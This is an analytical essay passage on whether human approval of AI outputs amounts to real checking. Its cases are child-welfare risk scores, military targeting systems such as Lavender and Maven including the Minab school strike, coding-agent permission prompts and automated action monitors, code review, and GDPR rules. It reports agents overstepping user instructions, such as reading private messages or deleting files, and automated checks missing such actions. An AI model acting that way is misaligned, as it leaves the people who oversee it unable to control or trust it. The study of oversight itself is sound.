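In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, researchers came much closer to knowing the right answers. Staff who take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect see a score from 1 to 20, computed from public records about the family, and decide whether to send an investigator. For the highest scores, investigation is the default, and a supervisor has to approve any decision not to investigate.

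After the county introduced the tool, a fault made it calculate some scores from incorrect inputs. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the scores the tool should have displayed, so for each call they had both the score the screener saw and the corrected one.

The researchers found that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. A screener who relied only on the score would treat two calls scored 18 alike, even if one should have been scored 9. Screeners investigated calls with mistakenly high scores less often than correctly scored calls with the same number, so they must have been responding to something besides the score.

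This is direct evidence that the screeners were checking, in the sense that their decisions depended on the facts of the case as well as the output. The fault occurred during ordinary work with real families, so the screeners were not changing their behavior for an experiment.

The fault did not affect families at random, so those whose records it garbled may have differed from others in ways that also affected the screeners. The corrected score is what the tool would have predicted without the fault, and that prediction could itself be wrong about the child. The screeners may not have noticed that a particular score was off, and may have simply given weight to what the caller told them. That still counts as responding to the facts, but it would help less with errors that nothing in the call revealed. The study also does not establish that children were safer as a result.

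The screeners had advantages the Polish counsellors lacked. They heard the caller's account, could look up the family's records themselves, and were deciding a question their office had handled before the tool existed. Needing a supervisor's approval did not stop them from disagreeing with the tool, while in Poland having to type a justification and seeing a warning in green seem to have deterred most counsellors.

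Riley cites other research suggesting that caseworkers' overrides in child welfare may reduce racial disparities and improve accuracy.

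## What do reports of seconds-long approval of military targets establish?

Researchers could judge the screeners in Allegheny County because they could work out which scores were wrong. Armed forces release almost nothing comparable about the targets they approve. The public argument relies mostly on two figures, about 20 seconds of review per targeted person in Gaza and one target struck every 86 seconds in Iran. The first is an anonymous officer's description of their own work. The second comes from dividing the length of a day by the number of targets struck, so it doesn't measure review time.

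### Lavender and the 20-second check

Israeli military intelligence used a program called Lavender to pick out suspected militants among Gaza's population. Abraham (2024) revealed the program in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation published jointly by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine and Local Call. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers. According to Progressive Hub's partial reprint, *Israel is using AI to direct its bombing terror campaign*, all six had served during the war and had worked directly with AI that generated targets.

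According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the investigation, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many of its chosen characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. The officers said Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90% accurate in identifying militants.

Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces the passage behind the 20-second figure. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check why the program had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

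Faster approval was already a goal before the war. In a book published under a pen name in 2021, an officer complained of a "human bottleneck" both in finding new targets and in deciding whether to approve them. He commanded Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, when the investigation came out.

At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 people once would take about 206 hours of human attention. Ten officers could finish in two 12-hour shifts. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, which fifty officers working 12-hour days could complete in a little over ten days. Trained analysts may have been scarce, but this is not much labour for an army deciding whether to kill 37,000 people. If the account is accurate, the reviews were short mainly because the army asked so little of the reviewers. (The real total may have been smaller still, because officers may have reviewed only the people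 they were about to bomb.)

What the officers checked matters more than how long they took. Suppose one in ten of the 37,000 people on the list, or 3,700, were not militants. If a tenth of those were women, checking only their sex would remove 370 people and leave 3,330 who were wrongly marked. Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, describes the 37,000 as men, and the check would remove nobody from an all-male list. It could catch most misidentifications only if most of the people wrongly marked were women, which is unlikely for a program designed to identify fighters.

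Such a check would still pass the test for improving accuracy, since it would hardly ever reject a real militant. A reviewer can therefore slightly improve outcomes while letting nearly every error through, and spending five minutes on the same check would not have helped.

Confirming a person's identity also doesn't settle whether to bomb them. Elliott, a war crimes researcher and former soldier, repeats an allegation that Gospel, a similar program for buildings, helped track relatively junior militants to their family homes. An officer who checked only that the target was male would not have learned from that check who else was in the house.

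### Testimony compared with a log

The 20-second figure for Lavender reviews is one officer's estimate of their usual practice during one period of the war. Common Dreams also quotes a source it calls "B.", who says verification took "just a few seconds", but B. may be the same officer. A log would show how long each review took, how many reviewers there were, how many people they rejected as targets and whether practice changed later. No such log is public, so nobody outside the army can calculate an approval rate. The evidence about Cigna's doctors is stronger in this respect, because their average of 1.2 seconds came from company documents.

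Testimony can also describe how reviewers spent their time, which a log of approval times leaves out. A record of "20 seconds, approved" would be consistent with an expert going straight to the most important evidence. The officer said that reviewers spent the 20 seconds checking the person's sex. If that is true, it is direct evidence that they did not respond to most of the facts of the case.

How much weight the account deserves depends on its sources, whom Fortune could not identify or verify. Six officers with first-hand experience are much better evidence than a rumour, and the conduct they described reflects badly on them. But they may not be typical of the people who approved targets, and outsiders can't check whether they worked in the same unit or saw the same stage of the process.

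### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. It told The Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and does not produce a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, also describe such tools as a preliminary step, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations in a "target room". Mimran says the lawyers and the commander sometimes send targets back.

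Elliott argues that the military explains what the programs are for and how approval is supposed to work, while the officers describe how people used the programs in the first weeks of the war. He points out that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews.

That reading is plausible, but failing to deny a claim only weakly confirms it. The officers may also have described only one stage of a longer process, in which case 20 seconds would not be the total time spent on a target. Mimran's account would be more useful if it included the number of rejections, since "sometimes" could mean far fewer rejections than wrong recommendations.

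Elliott also tries to check the military's account with arithmetic. The Israeli Air Force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in roughly the first 100 hours of its campaign, or about 36 an hour. From Mimran's estimate of up to 50 lawyers, Elliott guesses that about ten were on duty for targeting at any moment. He finds it implausible that they could have reviewed targets diligently at that pace, and concludes that the army "obviously" skipped important steps.

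Elliott's figures don't establish this, because ten lawyers sharing 36 targets an hour have nearly 17 minutes for each if one lawyer handles each target. That may be too little for a difficult case, but it is 50 times as long as the reviews the officer described. Elliott also acknowledges that the army had probably validated some of the targets before the war.

Cox, a former military lawyer who had taken part in thousands of target reviews, replied to the article. He said his objections had several times prevented strikes that would have killed civilians. But he argued that armies cannot have a lawyer review every file in large-scale combat, and that the lack of such review does not show a permissive attitude. He also warned against treating anonymous accounts as established fact.

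Elliott and Cox disagree most sharply about whether one group should check another's work. Elliott is alarmed by Fire Factory, a third Israeli program, because Mimran and Dahan describe it as combining the development of a target with the choice of weapon. He wants intelligence and operations staff kept separate so that the people who carry out attacks do not also decide whom to attack. Cox thinks separating them would make targeting worse and put more civilians at risk. If Elliott is right that Fire Factory merges the two roles, counting approvals would overstate the oversight, because two people working from the same combined assessment are not checking the target independently.

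### How Maven assembles and ranks targets

The American military started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video with computer vision. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data company Palantir. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes it as a digital map of the battlefield that now takes in about 179 data feeds, including intercepted signals. Users can click on a dot, take its coordinates and target it.

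In late 2024, Palantir's system was connected to Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says commanders can use the two together to generate lists of targets by criteria such as "radar station". The Brennan Center says the Pentagon is reportedly using AI in Iran to recommend targets, locate them, rank them by importance and assess whether attacking them is legal.

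Accounts of what Claude contributes conflict. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Manson says that language models speed up the processes around a decision. The difference affects what a human approval means, because the approver is reviewing the model's work if the model proposed the target, but mostly the analysts' work if they listed it years ago and software only moved it up the queue.

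Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, described the steps before a strike in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a panel discussion held just over three months into the war. Someone or something first discovers a possible target. Staff then nominate it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, decides whether to strike. Very sensitive targets may go to a four-star officer, the defense secretary or the White House. Staff choose and vet "deliberate" targets in advance. "Dynamic" targets appear during the fighting, as when someone emerges from a bunker, and the whole process can then take less than ten minutes.

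Small Wars Journal (2026) cites a New Yorker report that a person needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. The number of clicks describes the interface and doesn't show how long the person considered the strike, because a commander could spend a second or an hour between clicks.

### One target every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours. At 1,000 targets a day, the average is one every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment who spoke on the same panel as Shanahan, estimated that someone going through the targets one after another would have about 70 seconds for each decision.

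The condition at the end of that sentence is what makes the figure misleading. Eighty-six seconds is the average interval between targets for the whole force. The time available per target depends on how many people review targets at once:

| Reviewers working at any moment | Average time available per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes |
| 200 | 4.8 hours |

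The table assumes that one person reviews each target and that all the reviews take place during the same 24 hours, but either assumption could be wrong. Several people may have had to examine each target, which would leave each of them less time per target. Staff could also have reviewed deliberate targets weeks before that period. Calculating the maximum review time per target requires the total hours the reviewers worked, which the Pentagon has not published.

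The rate of strikes and the time an officer spends on each target cannot be calculated from each other. In Gaza, the Israeli Air Force was striking 36 targets an hour, or one every 100 seconds, while the officer in Abraham's investigation reported spending 20 seconds on each person.

The figure would be more informative about the top commander. A single commander who personally approved all 1,000 targets that day would have had at most 86 seconds per target on average, even without sleep. But several commanders may have shared the work, and they may have approved targets in groups or before the war. Shanahan expects conversations about ordinary targets to be very brief, because a commander relies on staff to have already checked the targets. Outsiders therefore most need to know how long the staff spent checking.

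The pace also slowed after the first day. Feldstein's figure of about 13,000 strikes in 38 days works out to an average of more than four minutes between strikes. The number of reviewers may have changed too, so the longer interval doesn't show that each target received three times as much scrutiny.

Official statements about speed are no easier to interpret. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that they had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region "from weeks to hours". He did not say when either period begins or ends. Software that assembles a file in seconds could leave a reviewer more time to read it, or it could lead commanders to expect the reviewer's answer in seconds too.

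Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, has said that humans make the final decisions on strikes, according to the journalist who chaired the panel. His statement describes who has formal authority, but it would be true even if a commander approved every file without reading it.

Shanahan was confident that a person checks every site before a large campaign, and said that this "must be" so. He also worried about rubber-stamping. In his experience, commanders work through the prepared list in about two weeks and then demand more targets. By July, according to sources O'Connor cites, Cooper had told Washington that the list in Iran was mostly exhausted. If staff strike the clearest targets first, a larger share of later proposals may be wrong, and reviewers would need to reject more of them just as pressure to approve them grows.

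The share of wrong targets in Iran is also unknown. Feldstein said either the figure was classified or nobody had calculated it. For Gaza, he mentioned an error rate of about 10% in strikes that used Lavender and Gospel. In the original reporting, the 10% described Lavender's identification of militants before anyone reviewed its output. The strikes would have the same error rate only if reviewers caught essentially none of these errors, and whether reviewers caught them is part of the dispute.

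### The school in Minab

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first morning of the war. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reports that the provincial governor put the time at 10.45, an hour after the first strikes. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. By June, the United States had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an Iranian Revolutionary Guards base, but had not officially admitted harming civilians.

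The Los Angeles Times, as summarised by The Decoder, gives the most detailed account of how the school became a target. American records classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the information never reached commanders. The Associated Press also reports, in a reconstruction carried by Iron Mountain Daily News (2026), that one analyst appears to have identified the building as a school years earlier.

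The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the record, and the New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old.

These repeated reviews show how human approval can miss an error. Someone who checks a target only against the record that produced it will find that the two match. If the record is wrong, the reviewer will miss that error whether the check takes 20 seconds or an hour. A source independent of the database might have exposed the mistake, such as the analyst's note, a recent image that someone examined closely or a public map.

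American military doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, that checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command did review its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. Someone reading a log of approvals could not tell whether targets had been vetted unless the log also recorded what each reviewer had consulted.

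### Human error or overreliance on AI

In March, the New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other technical means of gathering intelligence were to blame. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, citing the Times, says the investigation concluded that the cause was human error due to outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

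Later reports gave AI a larger role. In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. Erfan (2026) summarises the investigation in a partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, and writes that the review found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. The newsletter's headline mentions only AI, although its summary lists all four factors. O'Connor, drawing on several media reports, lists outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI.

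These findings can all be true because they concern different questions. The error seems to have started with people, who let a record go out of date and kept the correction in a separate system. Overreliance on AI could explain why nobody caught it before the strike. A person who expects software to have cross-checked 179 feeds may see less reason to ask how old the picture is. Relying too much on a machine is also a human error, and the system's design and the pace of work can encourage it, so calling this "human error" does not clear the AI system.

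Shanahan doubts that AI was the root cause. He suspects the school was a deliberate target from an existing list and that people failed to notice that a school had moved into a military compound. He said he had few facts and was relying on 36 years of experience. He also told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a profession while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. Feldstein thinks that, whether or not AI was involved, people were biased towards accepting the information as presented and had too little time to ask how old it was.

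Whether this was automation bias depends on what other evidence the reviewers could see. They did not have access to the analyst's note, but they might have had access to the "ignored warnings" if those concerned this site or the age of its imagery. If the reviewers had only the old record, studying the screen more carefully would not have saved the school, and the remedy is to connect the databases. If they had a warning and went ahead anyway, the remedy has to address why.

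To show that reliance on Maven caused the mistake, investigators would need to establish what Maven displayed about the building, which manual checks staff had dropped because of it, and whether similar mistakes were less common when planners worked without it. Such accidents also happen without modern AI. O'Connor compares Minab with the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed that accident on an overwhelmed crew.

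The Pentagon's own report might answer some of these questions, but the public has not seen it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted on 2 July that more than 120 days had passed without the findings being formally released. O'Connor reports that they were still unreleased on 26 November. Eight United Nations experts had called for an independent investigation on 12 March.

### American policy on human judgment

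The main American rule on autonomy in weapon systems, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Shanahan said people can interpret in many ways. The directive does not ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own, but it requires two senior reviews of them, one before design and one before the military fields them. Diplomats and campaigners often speak instead of "meaningful human control", which Shanahan says is a different standard, although people often confuse the two.

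The directive's focus on autonomous weapons leaves a gap, because Maven can propose a target for a person to approve and an ordinary missile to hit without any weapon choosing its own target. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defense bill for 2027 would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from killing people without real human control.

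Another proposal, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, would require human oversight or approval for intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons. Members of both parties introduced it in the House on 17 July. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill would also make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, which is more than a signature.

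This would give reviewers something to compare the recommendation with, which most people who approve recommendations in offices and hospitals do not have by default. But it might not have protected the school, because the old target database, which does not use AI, listed the building as a naval facility. Also, if the school was already on the list before the war, as Shanahan believes, it might not have counted as an AI-generated target. Requiring the second source to be recent and independent of the first would better fit the known facts of the case.

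Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission also discussed the problem on 16 September at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), where Feldstein was one of five witnesses. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

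Some targeting experts would rather fix the problem with more automation. They suggest that software compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon moved in this direction after the Los Angeles Times article, with a new initiative on AI agents. Such alerts could help in cases like Minab, where the missing fact was probably easy to find. They would work less well if the software flagged hundreds of harmless discrepancies a day, as prescribing systems do.

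### Whether anyone checks the results

Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official on the same panel as Shanahan, said that American agencies assess the damage after lethal strikes, and that the best practice is to have a separate unit do it. These assessments would help show whether approvals produce good outcomes, but only if the assessors also check whether the target was the right one. If the missiles at Minab went to the coordinates in the record, a damage assessment alone would show that they hit what the military had aimed at.

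Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether it came from a human or a machine. He said that, in his experience, civilian deaths often resulted from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing procedures could produce the same mistakes faster. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that would help protect civilians.

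*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation of Maven's early use in Somalia, is one of the few attempts to examine results. It found that civilian harm increased when the military introduced AI to its targeting there, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. This does not prove that Maven caused the increase, since the number of strikes, the rules for approving them or the places they hit may also have changed. To judge the people who approved the targets, investigators would also need to see the proposals those people rejected.

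## Do people who approve an AI agent's actions check them?

An AI agent is a language model that can act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Companies that sell agents can log every request a user approves or refuses, so they have the kind of record that outsiders lack for decisions about military targets. Much of the evidence comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale.

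### How an agent asks for permission

A programmer might ask a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent reads the code, changes files, runs a command to test the result, and repeats these steps until it has finished. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read files without asking. In its original default mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the user has to approve every file change and every bash command (a typed instruction to the computer). The program shows the proposed action and waits for an answer. The user can tell it not to ask again about similar commands. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode an automated check approves or blocks actions instead of the user.

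Other agents ask less often. OpenAI's Codex works inside a restricted part of the computer and needs approval only for actions that reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which examined five commercial agents, found that users of ChatGPT's agent mode could not approve or deny its actions in its remote browser.

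*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. The agents took about two million actions, or roughly 110 per session, and more than 45% of these were commands. A user who had to approve every command would face about 50 approval requests in an average session, not counting those for file changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) says some people turn the requests off because there are "hundreds of prompts per session".

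### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). The company thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve requests by reflex.

A high approval rate might mean that people aren't checking, but most requests are harmless, so a careful user would approve most of them too. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, yet it blocked 90.3% of the artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Users who refuse 3% of Claude Code's requests could be catching every bad one if only 1% should be refused. They would have to be missing some if more than 3% should be refused, but Anthropic has not published that share. Users may also refuse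 a safe command because they would rather do the job another way.

The rise from 93% to 97% is as ambiguous as the increased acceptance of IPIC's recommendations at the Home Office. The rise could also mean that the more cautious users had switched to auto mode. Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated the two figures the same way.

Neither figure covers actions that users have exempted from approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and Anthropic considers many of these rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all approval requests turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 reports the user had let actions go ahead automatically, and in 31 the approval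 request showed a command but didn't make its effects clear.

Users treat plans very differently from individual steps. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work, which counts against the idea that they accept whatever the agent offers. But rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes, and many of the rejected plans were probably safe. The two rates are compatible, because a user who has corrected the plan has less reason to object to the steps that carry it out.

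### The dangerous-command test

Anthropic's August article also describes an experiment on whether people check. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experiment changed the text of one permission request to show a "clearly dangerous" command, but nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

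Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The company also reports how often the two disagreed, from which one can work out the rest:

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the automated check and a tester, the testers would have added only six catches to the automated check's 937.

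Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. People who have approved dozens of harmless requests plausibly stop reading them, much as doctors may with drug alerts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the command.

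The article also doesn't list the dangerous commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. It doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless requests. If they did so about 3% of the time, like ordinary users, then testers late in a session were barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a safe one. The article also doesn't explain whether the automated check had the same information about each session as the tester.

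The setting could have biased the result in either direction. People who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. But the testers had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have read the command and decided it could do no real damage in a test environment. The 13.6% is therefore an uncertain estimate for developers working on their own code. It is still hard to reconcile with the belief that most people read each request and refuse the dangerous ones.

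Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers interrupt it less. The article announces auto mode as the new default and advertises that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. This commercial interest is a reason to want independent replication of the result. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in the comment *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands.

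In March, Anthropic was more cautious about comparing the automated check with human review. The check had missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude overstepped its instructions, and the company called it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on critical systems. Some of the 52 actions were in the collection because an employee had refused them, so some people do catch such actions in ordinary work.

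The August article also compares real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. A language model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Independent experiments with better results

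Two independent experiments found much higher catch rates. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action.

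Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, and the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows the agent built the file from the raw invoices. Twenty volunteers saw conventional requests, each with a short description of the action.

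| Experiment | Wrong requests shown | Wrong requests refused | Correct requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional request | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |

People in both independent experiments responded to the content of the requests, since they refused wrong ones far more often than correct ones. They also decided quickly, with Yan's participants spending an average of about eight seconds per action.

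Wrong requests were much rarer in Anthropic's test, which probably explains part of the difference, since people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The participants, the actions and the meaning of "wrong" also differed. In Yan's experiment, 30 of 34 people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The task didn't require the call, but many users might welcome it. Excluding that call, participants blocked about 68% of the unrequested actions.

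Better information also helped. Hossain and colleagues showed other volunteers the user's original restriction and a full log of the agent's steps, and these volunteers had a catch rate of 67.5%. The rate was 75.8% in a group that saw the same facts organised around the consequence of the action, though with so few people the advantage over the log is uncertain. The false override rate rose from 8.3% with the conventional request to 14.2% with the organised version, so these volunteers were more willing to object to any request. But they were also better at telling the two kinds of request apart. The d′ calculated from the pooled rates rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, a larger gain than the used-car buyers made with extra information. The median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16.

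Sending people fewer requests didn't make them more careful in Yan's study. Another group first set rules for whether to allow, forbid or decide each time on four types of action, such as spending money. They chose to decide each time in 114 of 140 rules. They then received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but approved 67% of the actions they saw that they hadn't asked for, while people who were consulted on every action approved 40%. The comparison is imperfect because people who had forbidden a type of action never saw requests for it. Even so, it suggests that fatigue from too many requests doesn't fully explain careless approval.

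### Less oversight or a different kind

Someone who stops approving each step may still be watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study published in February, found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

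Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but some of the increase in interruptions would happen even if users paid no more attention than before, because those who have switched off approval requests can no longer stop a bad step by refusing it and have to interrupt instead. The study also doesn't show that the sessions without approvals had more interruptions, and people who keep using a product for months may have differed from the start from those who quit.

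Experienced users still left 91% of turns uninterrupted, and we can't tell from the log whether they were watching. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, saying that these users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working.

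Much of the checking seems to happen after the agent has finished. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues analysed, users interrupted only 4.5% of turns, but pushed back after about 46% of them by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They pushed back about as often when the agent wrote virtually all the code. These users were early adopters, and a language model classified their messages, but the frequent pushback suggests that they were paying attention to the agent's work.

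Checking afterwards works well for code, because a programmer can discard a bad change before anyone uses it, but it can't restore a deleted database or recall an email. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions customers' agents took through its general interface were irreversible. If the share were the same in coding sessions of about 110 actions, there would be about one irreversible action per session. Moving from approving actions to monitoring them may change the kind of oversight for most of an agent's work, but it reduces oversight of irreversible actions unless the user happens to be watching when they occur.

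People can also object only to problems they notice. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the code that users kept. The scanner found 3.8 times as many new vulnerabilities per line where the agent had written more than 99% of the code as where people had written all of it.

### Code review when output doubles

Many software teams have a second check, in which a colleague reviews a proposed change (a "pull request") before it becomes part of the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied these reviews at a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

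| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests per month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Almost all the extra reviews were silent approvals, which may follow a careful reading but leave no evidence of one.

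Reviewers weren't especially lenient towards AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. Human review became thinner because there was so much more to review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, similarly found that the human review rate was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others, but that the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of the merged changes people made with AI in open-source projects received no review or comment from anyone else.

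Despite all this, the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise at the company. That is decent evidence against a sudden large increase in broken code. But a defect leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change rather than repair it. Reverts therefore miss security holes that nobody has found, code that will be hard to maintain, and bugs that developers fix with a new change. He and colleagues looked for such fixes and found no sign that AI-written changes led to a disproportionate number of them within two weeks, though they could match fixes to changes only roughly. The number of reverts per developer did rise, but more slowly than the number of pull requests.

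Reverts are even weaker evidence about the reviewers. Suppose 4% of proposed changes once had a serious defect and reviewers caught half of these, so 2% of proposals got through with one. If better tools cut the share of defective proposals to 2% and reviewers stopped catching any, 2% would still get through and the revert rate would stay flat. It would also stay flat if the AI reviewers caught the defects that people used to catch, or if the human reviewers had never caught many.

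## When does the law count a human's approval as a decision?

When a bank employee approves a decision about a customer without reading it, the customer may lose legal protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example.

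Organisations may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Under the contract and consent exceptions, they can also have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. These protections don't apply if a human made the decision, so an organisation could avoid them by having someone click "approve", unless regulators and courts examine what that person does.

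### Token involvement and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's national data protection regulators addressed this loophole in guidance they first issued in 2017 through a joint body, the Article 29 Working Party. They wrote that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

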